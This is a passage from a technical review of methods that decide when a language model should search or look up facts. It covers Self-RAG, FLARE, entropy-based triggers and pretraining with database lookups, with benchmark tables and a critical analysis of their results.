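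What counts as success depends on the task, and it need not be an answer. Kim gives the example "What is the capital of Georgia?" Without search, the model asks whether the user means the country or the US state. With search, it finds one of the two and answers too soon. Search does help with a question about Lothrop Stoddard's occupation, because the model has to look him up to find that he was a writer and journalist. The Georgia question would be hard to grade with an ordinary answer key, because the key would have to give credit for a request for clarification.

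The comparison gives what *When Should LLMs Search?* calls a partial oracle, with three values: no search, search and unsolved. It is partial because when both runs fail, there is no correct choice for the model to learn.

Training has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the oracle's choice. Preference optimization then takes a better and a worse response to the same question and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Kim scores the result by macro-F1, which is the average of an F1 score for "search" and another for "no search". The F1 score for "search" combines the share of the model's searches that were needed with the share of needed searches that it made, and the score for "no search" works the same way. Because the two scores are averaged, a model can't score well by always making the same choice. If half the questions needed a search,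 a model that searched every time would get only 0.33.

| Model | Macro-F1 before training | Macro-F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.708 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.705 | 0.837 |

The two models started from almost the same score but improved in different ways. Gemma mainly learned to skip needless searches, while Qwen also made more of the searches it had been missing. Kim reports that the gains came from better choices on individual questions, not from a change in the overall rate of searching. This is good evidence that a model can use its own successes and failures to learn when to search.

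However, macro-F1 measures agreement with the oracle, not whether answers are correct. "No search" covers both questions that the model would get wrong if it searched and questions that it gets right either way. Learning to skip a search on the second kind saves time but makes no answer more accurate. Questions also went unsolved for several reasons, including the model's limited ability, too few searches and poor use of what it found, and better timing alone would not fix all of these.

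All four methods decide once per question whether to search, usually before the model has written anything. Writing a biography requires this decision at many points.

### How Self-RAG gets its labels

Self-RAG makes the decision before every sentence. Asai and colleagues built the training data in four steps.

1. They showed GPT-4 an instruction, in many cases with the response, and asked whether "finding some external documents from the web helps to generate a better response". This gave 12,594 usable labels. Further prompts asked whether a passage was relevant, whether it supported a sentence and how useful the whole response was.
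2. They trained a critic, a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce these judgments cheaply. On held-out examples, its decisions about when to search agreed with GPT-4's 93.8% of the time.
3. The critic went through about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and responses. If it judged that a response called for a search, a program retrieved passages and split the response into sentences. The critic then decided for each sentence whether a search belonged before it. If so, the program inserted a search marker and a passage, together with tokens that grade the passage's relevance and its support for the sentence.
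4. They trained the final model, Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on the annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction, with loss masking over the retrieved passages.

After this the critic is no longer needed, because the final model has learned to write the markers itself. The expensive judge labels only a sample, and the method avoids reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also start from lookups that GPT-4o annotated, but they use them in pretraining.

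The training passages are probably better than those the model will find later. To retrieve them, the program used the instruction and the whole finished response as its query, so the query for Biden's birthplace would already contain "Scranton". When the trained model writes, its query can use only the instruction and the text so far. Toolformer's training questions have the same weakness.

At the start of each new sentence, Self-RAG compares the probabilities of the tokens for "search" and "do not search":

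*search if p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no)) > threshold*

A developer can adjust the threshold without retraining the model. Asai and colleagues set it to 0.2 for most tasks, so the model searches even when "no" is almost four times as probable as "yes". After a search, the model writes a candidate sentence from each of several passages, then ranks the candidates by their probability and by its own grades for relevance, support and usefulness. Much of Self-RAG's success may come from this ranking, which is separate from the decision of when to search.

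### Results on long texts

Asai and colleagues tested long-form writing on the biographies from FactScore and on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need answers several sentences long. Correctness on ASQA is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text. Citation precision measures whether the cited passages support the sentences, and citation recall measures whether the sentences have the citations they need.

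| System | Biographies: FactScore | ASQA: correctness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no search | 44.5 | 7.9 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, with search | 78.0 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training responses, with search | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| ChatGPT, no search | 71.8 | 35.3 | – | – |
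| ChatGPT, with search | – | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

Search accounts for most of the improvement in the biographies. Putting retrieved passages in plain Llama 2's prompt raised its FactScore by 33.5 points, and Self-RAG added 3.2 more. Some of those 3.2 points may reflect shorter texts, which FactScore favours. Asai and colleagues say the smaller model sometimes outscores the larger one because it tends to write shorter, well-supported answers.

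On ASQA, Self-RAG's answers were no more correct than those of the same base model trained on the same responses and given search results. Its citations were far better, but they aren't evidence about when to search, because Asai and colleagues set the search threshold to zero for this test, which makes the model search before every sentence.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time, using versions trained on 50,000 examples. Training without retrieved passages, or with one passage always attached and no grading tokens, made the results much worse. Always using only the top passage at inference caused a large drop on ASQA and on PopQA questions about rare subjects. That change removes both the choice of passage and the choice of when to search. Since the model already searched every time on ASQA, its drop there must come from losing the other passages.

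Varying the threshold is a more direct test. A higher threshold made Self-RAG search much less often, and its accuracy fell. The loss was small on PubHealth, a set of claims about public health, and larger on PopQA, where the model is less likely to know the answer. Developers can usefully trade some accuracy for fewer searches, but the result does not show that skipping a search improves what Self-RAG writes.

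The trained model also relies heavily on the passages it retrieves. On two short-answer sets, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from those passages, compared with 15–20% for other models that Asai and colleagues gave search results. This reliance is partly desirable, since a reader can check such answers against the passages. But the training may also have made the model less likely to use facts it had already learned.

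In two later comparisons, Self-RAG scored lower than systems that search on every question. Jeong and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version on their six datasets, and its output contained the correct answer 31.6% of the time. FLAN-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters and one search per question, scored 38.9%, although the base models differ too much for a clean comparison. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) used a benchmark of rare facts, on which Self-RAG scored 54.2%. The paper's own system scored 58.6% with a chat version of Llama 2 of the same size and no fine-tuning. It retrieves passages for every item, searches for several phrasings of the same relation, such as "educated at" and "alma mater", and uses GPT-4o-mini to summarise the evidence. For facts this rare, the quality of the search seems to matter more than choosing when to search.

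### Whether GPT-4 can see a smaller model's gaps

Self-RAG's labels are based on the text and don't account for what Llama 2 already knows. GPT-4 judges whether documents would improve a response, but nobody tests whether Llama 2 could have written the sentence correctly without them. At "Joe Biden was born in", GPT-4 would probably recommend a search because a birthplace is a checkable fact. Llama 2 may well know Biden's birthplace and is less likely to know a minor politician's, but the label would be the same for both. Asai and colleagues also used one set of annotations for both sizes of Llama 2, although the larger model presumably has fewer gaps in its knowledge.

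As a quality check, they looked at 20 of GPT-4's decisions about when to search and agreed with 95% of them. This shows that people and GPT-4 give similar answers to the same question, but not that the searches helped Llama 2.

One of their training examples shows that such a label can appear where the model has no knowledge gap. The instruction is to give an example of a situation where someone has to delegate tasks, and the response describes a manager planning an event. The critic placed a search before the sentence that lists the manager's tasks, such as booking a venue, and the retriever returned an encyclopedia entry on delegation. The scenario is invented, so the model had no missing fact to look up.

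Defenders of the approach can reply that a small model has so many gaps in its knowledge that it should look up nearly every checkable fact anyway. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that small models do worse when they search adaptively than when they always search. A judge that recommends too many searches would then do little harm, and retrieved passages also give the reader something to check. But this reply works only for weak models, and if it is right, there is less reason to teach them to search selectively.

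A later method, *BOUND* (2026), builds its training data at points where a smaller "student" model has to choose between searching again and answering. The final set is small, with 2,424 preference pairs from 983 questions. Where the evidence already suffices, the preferred continuation answers the question and the rejected one runs a plausible but unnecessary search. Both continuations must make sense given what the student can see at that point, which prevents the judge from relying on information the student lacks. But the visible text does not show what the student remembers, so the judge still cannot tell which facts the student could have supplied from memory.

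### Answer keys and labels that go stale

Correctness labels avoid this problem because they come from testing the model that will use them. But they require questions with known answers, and most of what people ask a model to write has no answer key. The methods above also attach a label to a whole question, for the opening decision about whether to search. That covers little of adaptive search as Huang and colleagues describe it, in which the model chooses after each new observation whether to continue, reword the query, verify, switch sources or stop.

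The skill seems to carry over to new questions. Labruna and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, and it still chose sensibly when to search. It is less certain that the skill carries over from short questions to the middle of a biography, and none of these experiments tests this. In principle, developers could split a finished text into single claims, as FactScore does, and test the model on each claim with and without search. That would require a reference source and many more runs.

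Correctness labels also apply only to one model at one time. In Jeong and colleagues' results, a single search more than doubled FLAN-T5-XL's score but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. Training the second model on labels from the first would make it search far too often. The labels depend on the search system too. When Wang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with other collections, accuracy on questions about particular people and events fell sharply, which would make some "search" labels wrong.

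Even an unchanged model gives unstable labels if its answers vary. If it gets a question right half the time, a single run could produce either label. Repeating the run would reduce this noise and give a probability of success instead of a yes or no.

Making new labels does not take much work, though. Jeong and colleagues made their outcome labels by running three strategies on 2,400 questions, and they could replace their separate classifier without changing the main model. Wang and colleagues' lookup method needs no training, only a fresh list of labelled questions. A method that stores the decision in the model's own parameters, like Labruna and colleagues', needs another round of fine-tuning. Self-RAG's labels go out of date more slowly because they never depended on the model's knowledge, but for the same reason they fit any particular model less well.

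### Which of these methods are self-supervised

All of these methods are supervised, though they compute their labels automatically. None is self-supervised in the strict sense, where the text alone supplies the signal. The method of Labruna and colleagues comes closest because it learns from the model's own errors, but finding those errors requires an answer key. Wang and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues also need an answer key to produce their labels, and the fallback labels of Jeong and colleagues draw on how people designed the datasets as well. Kim's labels depend on a judge's verdict about each run.

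Self-RAG trains its final model to imitate another model's decisions, because the search markers in its training text come from GPT-4 by way of the critic. It is therefore not self-supervised, even though its last stage is ordinary next-token prediction. Among the methods so far, only Toolformer gets its training signal from the unlabelled text itself.

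## The view that the model's own confidence is enough

Supporters of confidence triggers think developers can skip most correctness labeling because the model's token probabilities already indicate uncertainty. If a model spreads its probability over several towns after "Joe Biden was born in", it probably can't recall the right one. The signal takes very little compute, is available at every point in a text and changes automatically when developers replace the model.

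The argument depends on the model being well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it gives an 80% probability are true. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that large models tend to be well calibrated, and built FLARE on that assumption. FLARE needs no training, so it also works with a commercial model that developers can query but not modify.

### How FLARE works

FLARE searches once with the user's request and then writes the text sentence by sentence.

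1. The model drafts the next sentence from the request and the text so far, with no search results in view.
2. A program compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold. If they all reach it, the draft stays.
3. If any token falls short, the program turns the draft into a query and searches.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in view. These documents stay in place only until the next search replaces them.

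At a threshold of 0 FLARE never searches, and at 1 it searches for every sentence.

FLARE can keep errors in the draft, such as the wrong university for Biden, out of the query by deleting the improbable words. It can also have a second model turn those words into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well.

A low probability does not always mean that a fact is missing, since the model may have several good ways to phrase the sentence. DRAGIN (Su and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this. According to *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025), DRAGIN ignores common function words such as "the" and "of" when it looks for improbable tokens. It also builds its query differently, from keywords that it picks using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word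 contributes to the next prediction.

### What FLARE gained, and from what

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE in 2023 on a version of GPT-3.5, using at most 500 examples per dataset. Two of the tasks, ASQA and WikiAsp, required longer texts. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions, and in one variant the model also got a hint about what made the question ambiguous. For WikiAsp, the model had to write summaries that cover given aspects of a subject, such as a school's history. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require combining two facts. The WikiAsp scores come from an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the others are the share of correct answers.

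| Method | ASQA | ASQA with hint | WikiAsp | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 33.8 | 40.1 | 47.1 | 28.2 |
| Search once at the start | 40.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 | 39.4 |
| Search every sentence, using the previous one as the query | 39.9 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| FLARE | 41.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

On the longer texts, FLARE beat a single search by only one to three points, and with so few examples the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. FLARE did not significantly improve results on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that call for in-depth answers, but a single search did not help there either.

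The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA is much larger, but most of it came from better queries. When Jiang and colleagues searched for every sentence, using a draft of the next sentence as the query instead of the previous sentence raised the score from 39.0 to 48.8. Deleting doubtful words and choosing when to search account for the remaining gain of about two points. On ASQA with hints, searching for every sentence with the draft as the query scored 45.9, almost the same as FLARE.

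The trigger's main benefit was fewer searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped improving once FLARE searched for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common sense, accuracy fell once it searched for more than half. Searching once at the start also lowered the StrategyQA score from 72.9 to 68.6, whereas FLARE raised it to 77.3.

Jiang and colleagues also prompted the same model to write its own search calls in the text, much as Toolformer does. This version scored only 42.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Without training, the token probabilities were a better basis for searching than the model's own search calls, although the two versions also used different queries.

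### Measuring doubt with entropy

FLARE considers only the probability of the tokens in the draft. Entropy takes into account all the tokens that the model might have written at that point:

*entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all possible next tokens)*

It is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally probable. Suppose a model drafts "Scranton, Pennsylvania", and suppose (with invented numbers) that it gives three towns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two states probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With natural logarithms and without the comma:

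*entropy at the town = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03*

*entropy at the state = −(0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05) = 0.20*

*mean entropy = (1.03 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.61*

*maximum entropy = 1.03*

At a threshold of 0.8, a rule based on maximum entropy would trigger a search here, but one based on mean entropy would not. The mean can stay low when a long, otherwise predictable sentence contains one doubtful name. The maximum is high in that case, but it is also high when the only uncertainty is a single choice of wording. A third score, SAR, gives more weight to the tokens whose removal would most change the sentence's meaning.

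### How a score becomes a rule

A confidence trigger still needs a rule for how much entropy justifies a search, and that rule can be learned from data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have the model answer a set of training questions without search and compute an uncertainty score for each answer. They label each question by whether the answer was right, then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the score. The simplest classifier is a single threshold, chosen from 200 candidate values. They also tried logistic regression, a shallow decision tree, a small neural network and a method that looks at the 15 training questions with the nearest scores.

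Fitting a confidence trigger uses the same correctness labels as in the previous section, so it is a supervised method too. But it has far less to learn than a classifier that sees only the question. Even FLARE uses some labels, because Jiang and colleagues chose its settings based on its results on development questions.

### A comparison of 35 methods

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 uncertainty scores with eight published systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN, the Adaptive-RAG classifier and *SeaKR* (2024). *SeaKR* estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while making each prediction. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a keyword search over Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in the last three datasets in the table require several facts to answer.

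An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The number in brackets is the average number of searches per question.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.446 (0) | 0.176 (0) | 0.636 (0) | 0.318 (0) | 0.286 (0) | 0.106 (0) |
| Always search once | 0.496 (1) | 0.312 (1) | 0.610 (1) | 0.374 (1) | 0.410 (1) | 0.100 (1) |
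| Mean entropy | 0.498 (0.88) | 0.314 (0.95) | 0.650 (0.30) | 0.378 (0.93) | 0.410 (0.99) | 0.100 (1.00) |
| Maximum entropy | 0.506 (0.73) | 0.312 (1.00) | 0.650 (0.22) | 0.376 (0.95) | 0.414 (0.99) | 0.100 (1.00) |
| FLARE | 0.450 (2.07) | 0.238 (2.08) | 0.648 (1.39) | 0.424 (2.85) | 0.372 (4.07) | 0.090 (3.10) |
| DRAGIN | 0.480 (2.24) | 0.298 (2.14) | 0.666 (2.06) | 0.456 (2.92) | 0.430 (2.56) | 0.134 (3.15) |
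| SeaKR | 0.406 (1.00) | 0.268 (1.00) | 0.656 (1.00) | 0.398 (2.44) | 0.424 (1.76) | 0.118 (2.40) |
| Best uncertainty score for each dataset | 0.512 (0.81) | 0.318 (0.96) | 0.662 (0.28) | 0.384 (0.98) | 0.414 (0.99) | 0.104 (0.99) |
| Ideal chooser | 0.608 (0.55) | 0.360 (0.82) | 0.736 (0.36) | 0.500 (0.68) | 0.460 (0.71) | 0.164 (0.89) |

TriviaQA gives the strongest support for confidence triggers. Always searching lowers accuracy there, while using maximum entropy to decide when to search scores four points higher than always searching, with 0.22 searches per question. But never searching would have come within 1.4 points of that result, and the accuracy scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02. On SQuAD, the five confidence scores the study examines most closely save almost no searches, with between 0.95 and 1.00 per question.

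The ideal chooser helps explain the difference. Its search rates show that it searches exactly when the model's unaided answer is wrong, so we can work out from its score how often searching helps and how often it does harm. On TriviaQA, searching corrects 10.0% of all answers and spoils 12.6%, so choosing well matters. On SQuAD, it corrects 18.4% and spoils only 4.8%, so there is little to gain from skipping searches. Even the ideal chooser searches on 82% of SQuAD questions and wastes most of those searches, because it has perfect information about what Wu and colleagues call need but none about what they call utility.

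On 2WikiMultihopQA, systems that could search several times did better than any rule that allowed only one search, but they used more computation. DRAGIN called the model 5.8 times per question, compared with about twice for the entropy rules. Computing all 27 uncertainty scores took under an hour in total, while running DRAGIN or FLARE took 18 hours.

The way the study selected its results makes the uncertainty scores look better than they are. For each score, Moskvoretskii and colleagues reported whichever of the five classifiers gave the best answers. The row for the best score then shows whichever score did best on each dataset, chosen after the results were in. With 27 scores and a standard deviation of 0.02, some would look good by luck. A developer would have to choose one score and one classifier in advance.

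### Whether the scores track self-knowledge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured self-knowledge directly. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a question the model gets right without search receives a more confident score than one it gets wrong. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
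|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Entropy helps predict which questions the model can answer, but it still puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. It beats the Adaptive-RAG classifier on four of the six datasets, and mean entropy loses to the classifier only on 2WikiMultihopQA. DRAGIN is close to chance at this prediction even though its answers are among the most accurate, so its accuracy probably comes from searching often and writing good queries.

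The share of questions that a method classifies correctly is less informative than AUC. On SQuAD, DRAGIN and SeaKR both classify 82% of questions correctly, but only because they classify every question as one the model cannot answer, and the model gets 82% of them wrong.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then fitted each rule on one dataset and tested it on the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, and with the mean entropy rule it did not change on average. The rules got worse by a larger margin at predicting whether the model could answer without searching, and they tended to trigger more searches. On datasets where search usually helps, the extra searches would keep many of these wrong predictions from lowering answer accuracy.

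A further test used 1,659 factual questions from users of a system built by the company MTS AI, with answers rated for usefulness from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.442 without search and 0.736 with a search for every question. Maximum entropy triggered a search on 11% of questions and scored 0.488. Mean entropy triggered one on 42% and scored 0.601, slightly above the roughly 0.565 expected from random searches at the same rate. SAR scored 0.728 but searched on 91% of questions. The ideal chooser scored 0.743, barely more than constant searching, and a trigger could at best have halved the number of searches. None of the three methods came close to halving it without a clear loss in usefulness.

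All of these tests use short-answer questions. A fitted threshold may work less well in a biography, where many uncertain tokens concern only style.

### Two systems from 2026

*L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) uses mean entropy to decide when to retrieve passages for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, on 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0. The model first tries to answer from the opening two sentences of the relevant document. If the mean entropy over the first few tokens of its answer exceeds a threshold, the program retrieves three detailed passages and the model starts its answer again.

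| Rule | Accuracy | Retrievals avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 77.8% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 78.2% | 8% |
| Threshold 1.0 | 76.0% | 26% |

The savings are modest because the model is nearly always uncertain by this measure. Mean entropy averaged 1.72 for correct answers and 2.20 for wrong ones, both well above either threshold. Raising the threshold would avoid more retrievals but let through more errors. The task is also easier than searching the open web, since the model starts with a summary of the right document.

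*CWM* (Kim, Jeong and Choi, 2026) uses the perplexity of the question itself, so the decision requires no draft. It gives the model a set of instructions for tackling the question, including one to consider whether it needs outside knowledge. CWM strengthens that instruction's influence when perplexity is high and weakens it when perplexity is low, by changing the instruction's numerical representation inside the model.

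The tests covered three models and 100 questions per dataset, and every search returned the correct passages. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B with the same menu but no perplexity signal searched on 56% of the questions and got 37% right. With the signal, averaged over several settings, it searched on 85% and got 51% right. But when every search returns the correct passages, searching more helps even if the model chooses badly when to search. Qwen3-14B searched on every question in all three datasets with or without the signal, so the signal had no effect on when it searched.

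Perplexity is also an indirect measure of doubt about the answer. An oddly worded question about Biden's birthplace would have high perplexity even if the model knew the town, while a plainly worded question can have low perplexity even if the model has never seen the answer.

### Confident errors

The main objection to all these triggers is that a model can be confidently wrong. If it gives "Wilmington" a probability of 0.98 as Biden's birthplace, the entropy is only about 0.10, too low to trigger a search at any reasonable threshold. A threshold low enough to catch this error would also trigger searches on a great many correct sentences. Toolformer's loss filter would catch the error during training, because the retrieved page contains the correct town.

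One reply is to sample several answers and search if they disagree. This helps when the model is guessing, since its answer may be "Wilmington" once and "Scranton" the next time. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison, a score based on how similar the sampled answers were reached an AUC of 0.74 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.72 for mean entropy, but it did worse than mean entropy on SQuAD, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Sampling also takes more computation, and the study's count of model calls appears to leave out the extra samples. It doesn't help with a firmly learned error, because the model will repeat the error in every sample.

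Kim and colleagues report signs of this problem on StrategyQA. With Qwen3-14B, SeaKR and Rowen (another system that compares several answers) searched on only about a quarter of the questions. They scored 72% and 70%, while the model scored 78% with no passages and 95% when always given the right ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that sampling can make a system overconfident. Missed searches alone can't explain the low scores, because skipping every search would still have given 78%. Differences in how the systems write their answers, or chance in a sample of 100, must account for the rest.

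The other reply is that a model's internal states may reveal uncertainty that its output probabilities do not. *SeaKR* starts a search when the uncertainty estimated from these states passes a threshold. It then ranks the retrieved passages by how much each reduces that uncertainty. This measure resembles Toolformer's loss reduction, but SeaKR can compute it while writing because the calculation does not require the true continuation.

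SeaKR had the best AUC of any method on SQuAD and TriviaQA, but did worse than guessing on 2WikiMultihopQA. Its good scores also didn't lead to good decisions about when to search. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the original paper's threshold because it gave the best results, but at that threshold SeaKR searched once for every question in the three single-fact datasets. Three simpler scores computed from internal states generally ranked below the token-probability scores for both accuracy and self-knowledge, and were harder to fit. Later work trains probes on internal states to detect invented names in long texts, which is closer to the decision a model makes partway through writing a biography.

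## The view that facts to look up should be fixed during pretraining

Confidence triggers start a search when a trained model's confidence is low, so they miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Supporters of the fourth view avoid this problem by deciding before training which kinds of facts the model should not store. They put those facts in a database and train the model from the start to look them up. After "Joe Biden was born in", the text makes clear that a birthplace comes next, so the model can look it up without first estimating whether it has learned the town.

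Zhao and colleagues distinguish common knowledge from specific knowledge, using a sentence about Napoleon's birth as an example. Common knowledge includes the fact that a person has a mother and was born at some place and time, which helps a model predict sentences about anyone. The date, the town and the mother's name are specific to Napoleon, and the model would have to memorise each one separately.

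### How many facts fit in a model

Part of the case for this view is that a model has limited room for facts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising. They estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits, based on synthetic facts. A later experiment with random data, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), found only 0.78 bits for its own models. The figure clearly depends on the set-up, but storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which gives a simple limit:

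*facts a model can store ≤ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per fact*

The database discussed below holds 54.6 million facts with 16.2 million distinct values. Picking one of 16.2 million equally likely values takes about 24 bits, so the whole database could take up to 1.3 billion bits. A model with 382 million parameters has room for about 0.8 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 1.4 billion at 3.6. The facts actually need fewer bits, because some values, such as common nationalities, are easy to guess, but the model also needs room for everything else it learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a much larger public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

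Looking up a fact requires much less of the model, which only has to copy the person's name from the text, name the relation and copy the value that the database returns. The procedure is the same for every person, so the model does not need more parameters as the number of facts grows. This argument assumes that a small model can learn the procedure reliably, which only experiments can establish.

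### How the Cornell models learn to look facts up

The main experiments are in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, by Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University. They call their systems limited memory language models, but called them large memory language models in the 2025 version of the paper. The group prepared the training text in three steps.

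1. GPT-4o inserted lookups, each with its entity, relation and value, into a small set of passages. The main text of the paper gives the size of this set as 1,000 documents, while the appendix lists 2,000 passages for training the final annotator and 19,000 for training the model that cleaned its data.
2. A "corrector", a briefly trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, computed the prediction loss on the entity and relation in each lookup. The program discarded the 10% of lookups with the highest loss.
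3. An "annotator", the same Llama model trained on the cleaned passages, added lookups to the whole training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The second step removes queries that depend on something the passage mentions only later, a problem that also affects Toolformer and Self-RAG. Such queries are hard for the corrector to predict from the preceding text. This step uses prediction loss to test whether a model could have produced the query at that point, whereas Toolformer uses it to test whether a result helps.

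The annotated lookups also form the database, which covers 9.5 million entities. Its relation names are inconsistent, with 8.5 million different ones, about one for every six facts. The system therefore accepts approximate matches, so a query for Napoleon's "birthday" can find the entry for his "birth date". If no entry is similar enough, the database returns "unknown".

Zhao and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the annotated text, excluding the returned values from the loss. The model can copy the town from the result into its sentence, so it gains little by memorising the town.

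This gives the method an advantage over Self-RAG, in which GPT-4 recommends searches without information about what Llama 2 remembers. For the Cornell models, the facts to look up are marked before pretraining. If loss masking works, the model never learns those facts, so the lookups match the gaps in its knowledge.

### Three ways to measure perplexity

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether lookups make new Wikipedia text easier to predict. Each lookup model had a standard counterpart with the same architecture, trained on the same text without lookups. Comparing their perplexities is difficult because the lookup model reads and writes extra tokens. The paper therefore reports three versions:

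*static perplexity = exp(loss on the original text ÷ tokens in the original text), with correct lookups supplied*

*dynamic perplexity = the same calculation, with queries written by the model and whatever values the database returns*

*normalized perplexity = exp((loss on the original text + loss on the queries) ÷ tokens in the original text), with correct lookups supplied*

A model could have a low static perplexity by copying the values it receives, even if it had never learned to write a query. Dynamic perplexity tests whether the model's own queries return useful values. Normalized perplexity counts how hard the queries are to predict, so a model can't score well if its queries are as hard to predict as the facts they look up.

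| Architecture and parameters | Standard model | Static | Dynamic | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 14.1 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 12.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 7.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The lookup models did better on all three. Taking logarithms of the last row gives the average loss per token. Correct lookups reduce the loss on the text by about 0.39, and predicting the queries adds back about 0.16, for a net reduction of 0.23. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that learning to look up a fact is easier than memorising it.

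The results provide less evidence about when to look something up. For the dynamic score, the program forced lookups at the positions the annotator had chosen. In *Co-LMLM*, a follow-up from the same group, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this makes the score somewhat optimistic, because it ignores whether the model would have started a lookup there. They therefore added the loss on the opening marker to get a worst-case score for their new models, which still beat the standard models by that measure.

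### Biographies and short facts

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether the text was more accurate. They had the models write 100 biographies for FactScore, and also tested them on T-REx and on PopQA questions about rare subjects. All scores are percentages.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| With lookups, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
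| Same lookup model, database disabled | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

With lookups, the small model came close to the FactScore of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times its size. The lookup model's biographies contained 33.7 facts on average, compared with 32.4 for the standard model, so the gain did not come from writing less. Zhao and colleagues also report a similar gain when they leave out FactScore's penalty for short texts.

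But these scores do not measure how well the model decides when to start a lookup. For the biographies, before the model chose its next token, the program added 5 to the score of the marker that opens a lookup. This multiplied the marker's odds by about 150, so the model started lookups even where it had given them a low probability. On T-REx, the program forced a lookup at the missing word. Toolformer's published scores have a similar weakness.

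The T-REx gain also depends on the scoring rule. The table uses the five-word rule from Toolformer's tests. When only the first token counted, the 382-million-parameter model scored 34.6 with lookups and 34.5 without, though the smaller models still gained about four or five points.

Even with lookups, about two-thirds of the claims in the biographies lacked support. In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, for example, the model correctly looked up his birth date. But when it looked up the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013" anyway. The model had started the lookup at the right point, but the approximate match returned the wrong kind of value. The standard model did much worse, describing Ko Itakura as an album by a Japanese singer.

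FactScore favours the lookup model, because it checks answers against Wikipedia text and the model's database is a condensed copy of that text. The comparison with the standard model is still fair, because that model was trained on the same articles. The comparison with Llama 2 7B is less fair, because Llama answered from memory and was trained on much broader text. The lookup model also scores higher than Toolformer on T-REx, but that is not evidence of a better method, because Toolformer was tested with Wikipedia search blocked.

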